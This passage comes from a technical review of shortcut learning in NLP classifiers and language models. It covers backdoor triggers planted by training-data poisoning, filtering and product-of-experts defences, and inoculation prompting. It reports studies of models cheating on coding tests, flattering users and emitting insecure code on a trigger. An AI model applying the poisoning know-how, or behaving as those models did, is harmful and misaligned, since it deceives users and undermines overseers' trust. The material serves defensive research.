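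Inserting a second code, without giving the debiasing method any information about it, would show whether the model has switched to another shortcut. Adding one takes almost no extra work, but none of the main experiments with label codes in SNLI or MNLI did so.

Natural shortcuts don't allow such exact comparisons, so the report of an experiment needs more detail:

- Accuracy for each class and each construction in HANS.
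- The score of every run, with as many runs for standard training as for the debiased model.
- Results on tests for shortcuts that the method did not target, including any that got worse.
- The data used to choose the settings.

An evaluation should include probing if it makes claims about the model's representation. It should then report the compression figure alongside the figures for pretrained BERT, for standard training, and for a feature that the task requires. To support a claim about behaviour, an experiment needs to change the shortcut and record whether the prediction changes.

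## Backdoor triggers and shortcuts in large language models

Attackers who can add to a model's training data can insert shortcuts too. They put a particular word, sentence or style into a small share of the examples and give all of those examples the same label, the target. A model trained on this data behaves normally on ordinary text but tends to predict the target whenever the feature appears. Security researchers call the feature a trigger, the altered examples poisoned, and the learned behaviour a backdoor. A backdoor could, for instance, let abusive posts past an automatic hate-speech filter.

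A trigger is a kind of shortcut, and the table compares it with the label word that He, Zha and Wang put in front of SNLI hypotheses.

| | Label word in SNLI | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples that carry it | All | Usually 1% to 20% in these experiments |
| How often it matches the training label | 93% at a cheating rate of 0.9 | Nearly always |
| Labels it points to | All three | Only the target |
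| Training labels | Correct | Often wrong, because the attacker changes them |
| Purpose | Measuring reliance | Controlling predictions without anyone noticing |

Debiasing can work even when a trigger strongly predicts the target label, because the trigger is absent from most of the training set. By contrast, DRiFt's main model learned nothing when the label word was right on every SNLI example. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of 10,000 examples. If a bias-only model predicts the target with certainty on those 500, they contribute no gradient to the main model, which learns the task from the other 9,500. The trigger never occurs in those, so they give the main model no evidence linking it to a label.

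Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate. They add the trigger to test examples whose correct label is not the target label, then calculate the share that the model assigns to the target. This is a reversed test, since the trigger always points to a wrong label. A model without a backdoor doesn't score zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes and the trigger can distort the text, so the rate should be compared with that of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

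### A product of experts that allows for wrong labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, turned the product of experts into a defence. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they use a small "trigger-only" model made of the first few layers of the main model's architecture. They expect it to pick up the backdoor because a trigger is easier to learn than the task. The two models train together, and their combined prediction is

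c_k ∝ p_k · b_k^β,

where p is the main model's prediction, b is the trigger-only model's, and β is a constant. With two labels, β = 2 turns a trigger-only prediction of 0.9 into 0.988, which leaves the main model even less to gain from learning the trigger. Because β is fixed, the main model can't switch the trigger-only model off, as it can with the gate in learned-mixin.

Wrong labels create a problem that label codes don't. An SNLI example with a helpful code still has the correct label, so anything the main model learns from it is useful. A favourable film review that an attacker has relabelled as negative teaches the model something false, and the product of experts removes this effect only where the trigger-only model is certain. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried four remedies, one at a time:

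- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence.
- Label smoothing trains towards slightly uncertain targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a loss that treats the model's own prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.
- R-Drop runs each example through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.

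A defender also has no clean data for choosing β and the other settings, so the method builds a substitute from the training set. It treats examples as probably poisoned when the trigger-only model is very confident and the main model is not, and as probably clean when the reverse is true. A good setting gives the main model low accuracy on the first group and high accuracy on the second. This avoids tuning on the test set, a practice that weakened the case for Clark and colleagues' entropy penalty. But the substitute depends on the same two models, so if the trigger-only model misses a trigger, the substitute will probably miss it too.

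The experiments used BERT on film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual grammatical structure, or a mixture of these. The poisoned share was 5% for word and sentence triggers and 20% for grammatical and mixed triggers. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in percent.

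| Training | Reviews, words | Reviews, structure | News, sentence | News, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned data | 11.18 / 91.16 | 25.22 / 91.16 | 0.67 / 94.49 | 5.23 / 94.49 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 97.81 / 90.94 | 95.83 / 89.73 | 100 / 94.42 | 99.84 / 94.50 |
| Product of experts | 9.98 / 90.55 | 29.06 / 89.46 | 0.42 / 91.83 | 12.65 / 90.29 |
| With R-Drop | 6.14 / 91.16 | 23.03 / 88.85 | 0.82 / 92.51 | 11.30 / 92.47 |
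| With label smoothing | 9.99 / 90.83 | 17.98 / 90.12 | 0.00 / 94.36 | 0.05 / 90.13 |

The plain product of experts provides most of the protection against the attack. The remedies for wrong labels matter more for clean accuracy, at least on news, where the plain product lost 2.7 to 4.7 points across the four kinds of trigger. On film reviews, there was little lost accuracy to recover. On tweets with a word trigger, R-Drop reached 84.87%, above the 83.47% of a model trained on unpoisoned data. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled examples in the original dataset. None of the four remedies was consistently best.

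Some attack success rates are suspiciously low. With label smoothing, the structural trigger succeeded on 0.05% of news items, although a model that had never seen a poisoned example made the same mistake on 5.23%. Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret such results as extra robustness. The main model may instead have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label, as happens when the bias-only model is overconfident, and this would also lower the attack success rate. Adding the trigger to examples whose correct label is the target would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that avoids the target would misclassify them.

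The defence also worked on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On reviews and tweets, attack success fell from more than 90% to less than 20% for every trigger, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

### Filtering out the poisoned examples

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, look for the trigger in the data before training any model. They use the z-statistics with which Wu and colleagues cleaned their generated NLI data. If a share p of all examples has a given label, and a share p̂ of the n examples containing some word has it, the word's score is

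z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A word that appears in 100 reviews, all negative, gets a score of 10, while one that appears in 10,000, all negative, gets 100. A trigger stands out because, unlike most ordinary words, it is frequent and always appears with the same label. He, Xu and colleagues delete every example containing a word whose score lies at least 18 standard deviations from the average. They do the same for paths through a sentence's grammatical tree, to catch triggers that involve structure instead of particular words.

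One of the four datasets, QNLI, is close to NLI. The model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. With a fifth of the training set poisoned and no defence, attacks on BERT succeeded at least 99% of the time.

| Trigger in QNLI | No defence | After filtering | Unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
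| Grammatical structure | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

Average clean accuracy was 90.5% with the filter and 90.7% without it, even though the filter removed between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples across the four datasets, along with the poisoned ones. Deleting easy examples from ordinary SNLI had been far more harmful because the remaining examples contradicted the clue, whereas most of the examples that remain here don't contain the trigger.

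The filter has to catch almost every poisoned example, though. On AG News it removed 93% of the examples with a structural trigger, but the ones it missed, 1.4% of the original training set, were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. Stronger models may need even fewer. On QNLI the filter missed 0.5% of the structural examples, about 100, and the attack succeeded on 60.3% of test examples with RoBERTa, compared with 19.1% with BERT. The filter doesn't depend on the model, so RoBERTa probably learned more from the same few examples.

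A low poisoning rate affected the filter less than it affected the other defences. With 1% of QNLI poisoned, a version of the filter that checks only words cut the structural attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%, while two defences that look for outliers in a trained model's representations left it above 83%. With 1% of the film reviews poisoned, the word filter missed 17% of the poisoned examples and the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time.

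*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a 2025 survey, proposes using methods such as invariant feature learning against triggers, and using trigger detectors to find natural shortcuts. The second looks harder because detectors depend on triggers leaving a distinctive mark on the data or the model, whereas a natural shortcut such as the word "not" is common, only partly predictive, and needed for the task.

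Testing suspicious examples on their own can also mislead a defender. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone could create a backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data.

### A cue planted in the prompt

A large language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) asked whether it learns shortcuts in the same way. Their prompts contained four examples, and those with one label ended in a cue, either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then tested the model on examples that had the cue but a different label.

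They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. On one set of film reviews, GPT-2-large's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with the word cue, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. The table gives OPT's averages over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with the word | Loss with the sentence |
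|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The models lost accuracy mainly when the prompt linked the cue to a label and the test example also contained the cue. In two controls, putting the cue only in the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly every case, and putting it only in the test examples changed accuracy by less than 4 points. One example was enough to link the cue to a label, and in prompts with eight examples, a cue in one of them reduced accuracy more than a cue in four.

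Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues, but the evidence for a trend is thin. With the word cue, the largest OPT model lost about twice as much as the next largest, but losses didn't rise steadily with size among the three smaller ones. With the sentence cue, all four lost about the same amount. The smaller GPT-2 was near chance to begin with, so its small losses with the word cue aren't evidence that it resisted the shortcut. All of these models are much weaker than current ones.

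Prompting avoids a shortcut that exists only in the training data. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, had a language model rewrite true and false news items in a set style, so that the style went with one label in training and with the other in the test. When the style was positive or negative sentiment, BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 9.1%. Three detectors with built-in debiasing followed the cue almost as closely, falling from 76.9–78.4% to 8.9–17.0%. Llama 3, which was prompted, not trained, fell only from 58.8% to 52.6%, and Mistral from 53.9% to 51.9%. But these two were hardly better than chance on ordinary items and never saw the training data that contained the shortcut, so their stability doesn't show that they would resist it if fine-tuned on that data.

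### Naming the shortcut during training

Fine-tuning does teach large models planted shortcuts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics that the review mentioned. The researchers planted a shortcut by selecting training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern.

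Their remedy was to tell the model about the shortcut in every training prompt, with a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left the sentence out at test time. Over at least ten runs per setting, the best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a warning at test time. Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, helped much less.

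The instruction has much the same role as the bias-only model in a product of experts. It already makes the model rate ambiance reviews higher, so the training examples give the model little further reason to learn that habit. Wichers and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let T be how strongly a model shows an unwanted trait, here the preference for ambiance, and T* the level that fits the training data. Then

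change in T under a neutral prompt = k · (T* − T with the instruction, before training),

where k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose T runs from 0 to 100, T* is 90 and k is 1. An untrained model shows the trait at 10 under a neutral prompt and at 80 with the instruction. Ordinary training would raise the trait from 10 to 90, but training with the instruction raises it only to 20. An instruction that produced a level of 95 would lower the trait to 5. This is the same overcorrection that an overconfident bias-only model causes.

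The formula implies that a good instruction brings out the trait strongly before training, which is easy to check. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training and how well it worked was 0.90. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings, which involved cheating on coding tests, flattering the user and writing toxic replies. In a separate toy experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of the 32 combinations the researchers measured.

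The toy experiment also produced a failure. The training answers were both empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the empathy. Asking for playful answers during training kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning most of the empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

The shortcut in the restaurant data had no exceptions, the same condition under which every method failed with the label word in SNLI. The results probably differed because Llama 3 could already judge sentiment to some extent before fine-tuning, and because the shortcut didn't fully determine the rating, so the model still had to read a review to choose between 3 and 4. The instruction also supplies information from outside the training set, which He, Zha and Wang said was missing when the shortcut is at full strength.

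Inoculation prompting works only if someone knows the shortcut well enough to describe it, although the description need not be exact. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained a model on insecure code that always came with a trigger and secure code that never did. Including an instruction that the model misbehaves when it sees "an unusual token" made the trigger much less effective, even though the instruction didn't identify the token or the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger had little effect.

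The unwanted behaviour may still appear under other prompts. When Wichers and colleagues put the sentence about ambiance back at test time, the inoculated model relied on the shortcut more than a model trained without the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of this problem in models trained on harmful examples such as insecure code. Inoculation removed the bad behaviour under standard prompts, but it returned under the original instruction, under harmless prompts of a similar form, and even under some prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples with written reasoning, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. An evaluation therefore needs reversed tests under both neutral prompts and prompts that resemble the training instruction.

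### Stating the right rule

Researchers can also state the correct rule in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a task whose training data fit both the correct rule and a shortcut. Each of the 200 training examples has two numbers and an answer that equals both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. Given 17 and 5, a model that learned the first rule answers 19, and one that learned the second answers 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the first kind of answer 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

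Their method computes the loss on each example three times: as it stands (L₀), with a sentence stating the right principle in front (L₊), and with a sentence stating the misleading one (L₋). It then minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ are constants. The minus sign rewards the model for failing to produce the answer when the prompt recommends the wrong rule. With sentences that told the model which number to use, it followed the chosen rule on 96.3% of tests when that was the first number and 100% when it was the second. The test prompts contained neither sentence.

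A more realistic experiment uses a shortcut similar to the codes inserted in MNLI. The model chooses among five diagnoses for an invented patient, and some case notes include an early suggested diagnosis that adds no medical evidence. The suggestion is right in 70% of the training cases that include one and always wrong in the test cases.

| Training | No suggestion | Misleading suggestion | Gap |
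|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.8% | 37.0% | 28.8 |
| Right principle in every training prompt | 64.0% | 43.7% | 20.3 |
| All three versions, all losses minimised | 68.1% | 40.9% | 27.2 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 68.2% | 45.2% | 23.0 |

The method has the highest accuracy in both conditions, but 2.4 of the 8.2 points it gains on misleading cases also appear when there is no suggestion. Adding the right principle to the training prompts left a smaller gap between the two conditions, so by that measure it reduced reliance on the suggestion more, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 1.8 points.

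Inoculation trains the model to give the training answer when the prompt describes the shortcut, while Gao and colleagues' negative term trains it not to give that answer. Both seem to help, but on different tasks, so these results don't show which is the better way to use a description of the shortcut.

### Letting a language model look for the shortcut

If nobody knows the shortcut, a language model can propose candidates. *UNMASK* automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of code to detect it. A second language model checks the code. *UNMASK* then tests whether each pattern is linked to a label in one part of the data and whether the link holds in another.

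The procedure selected ten patterns from 5,000 MNLI examples, including three versions of word overlap (associated with entailment), negation (contradiction) and hypothesis length (neutral). For each pattern, it checks whether the trained model still favours the label associated with the pattern when that label is wrong. Only patterns that pass this check go on to the test in which a language model edits them out. People inspected 100 of the edited pairs and found that 94 kept their correct label.

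In one of the ten patterns, the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The odds of contradiction are about ten times as high with this pattern as without it, compared with 2.9 times for the word "never" alone. Yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern, which shows why the last steps matter. RoBERTa also did not use three contradiction patterns that BERT used.

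A bias-only model then took the verified patterns as input. With a product of experts and inverse weights, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. BERT's gain on HANS is large, but it started about 10 points lower than in most other papers, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. On ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool NLI models, BERT trained with a product of experts scored between 23% and 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

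RoBERTa's advantage on HANS doesn't extend to every shortcut. On CivilComments, where words for identity groups correlate with toxicity labels, RoBERTa with standard training scored 55.7% on its worst group of comments, compared with 59.0% for BERT. Both are base-sized models that predate current large language models, so we can't infer from these scores how current models would perform on HANS.

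The search for patterns also works on human preferences between chatbot answers. In the safety questions of RewardBench2, a test set for models that score answers, an apologetic refusal predicted the preference label with 100% precision. *UNMASK* tested no scoring model on these patterns, so they are only correlations. A refusal may also be the right answer to a safety question, which would make it part of the task rather than a shortcut.

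### Erasing the shortcut from the embeddings

Some methods remove the shortcut from a text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for broad concepts, such as food, which a sentiment model may associate with positive reviews. GPT-4o labels each review with a concept, and a classifier learns to recognise the concept from the embedding. A small network then changes the embedding until that classifier is as uncertain as possible. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from the changed one, which helps keep the first from discarding too much information.

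Another network brings the original embedding closer to the changed one, and a constant controls how much of the concept remains. On test sets where the concepts were balanced between positive and negative reviews, F1 rose by about 10 points for IMDB film reviews and 2 points for Yelp reviews.

The two goals conflict, however. If the second network could rebuild the embedding perfectly, anyone could recover the concept by rebuilding the original embedding from the changed one. The procedure would then have hidden the concept from one classifier without removing it. Training a new classifier on the changed embeddings would test this, as Stacey and colleagues did with their hypothesis encoders.

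More thorough removal can damage the task. *UNMASK* also tested LEACE, which erases chosen features by projecting the representation onto directions that carry no linear information about them. After the verified MNLI patterns were erased, BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI, and its SNLI accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%. RoBERTa lost only 2 points on SNLI. The erased patterns included negation, so the damage fits Joshi and colleagues' finding about necessary features.
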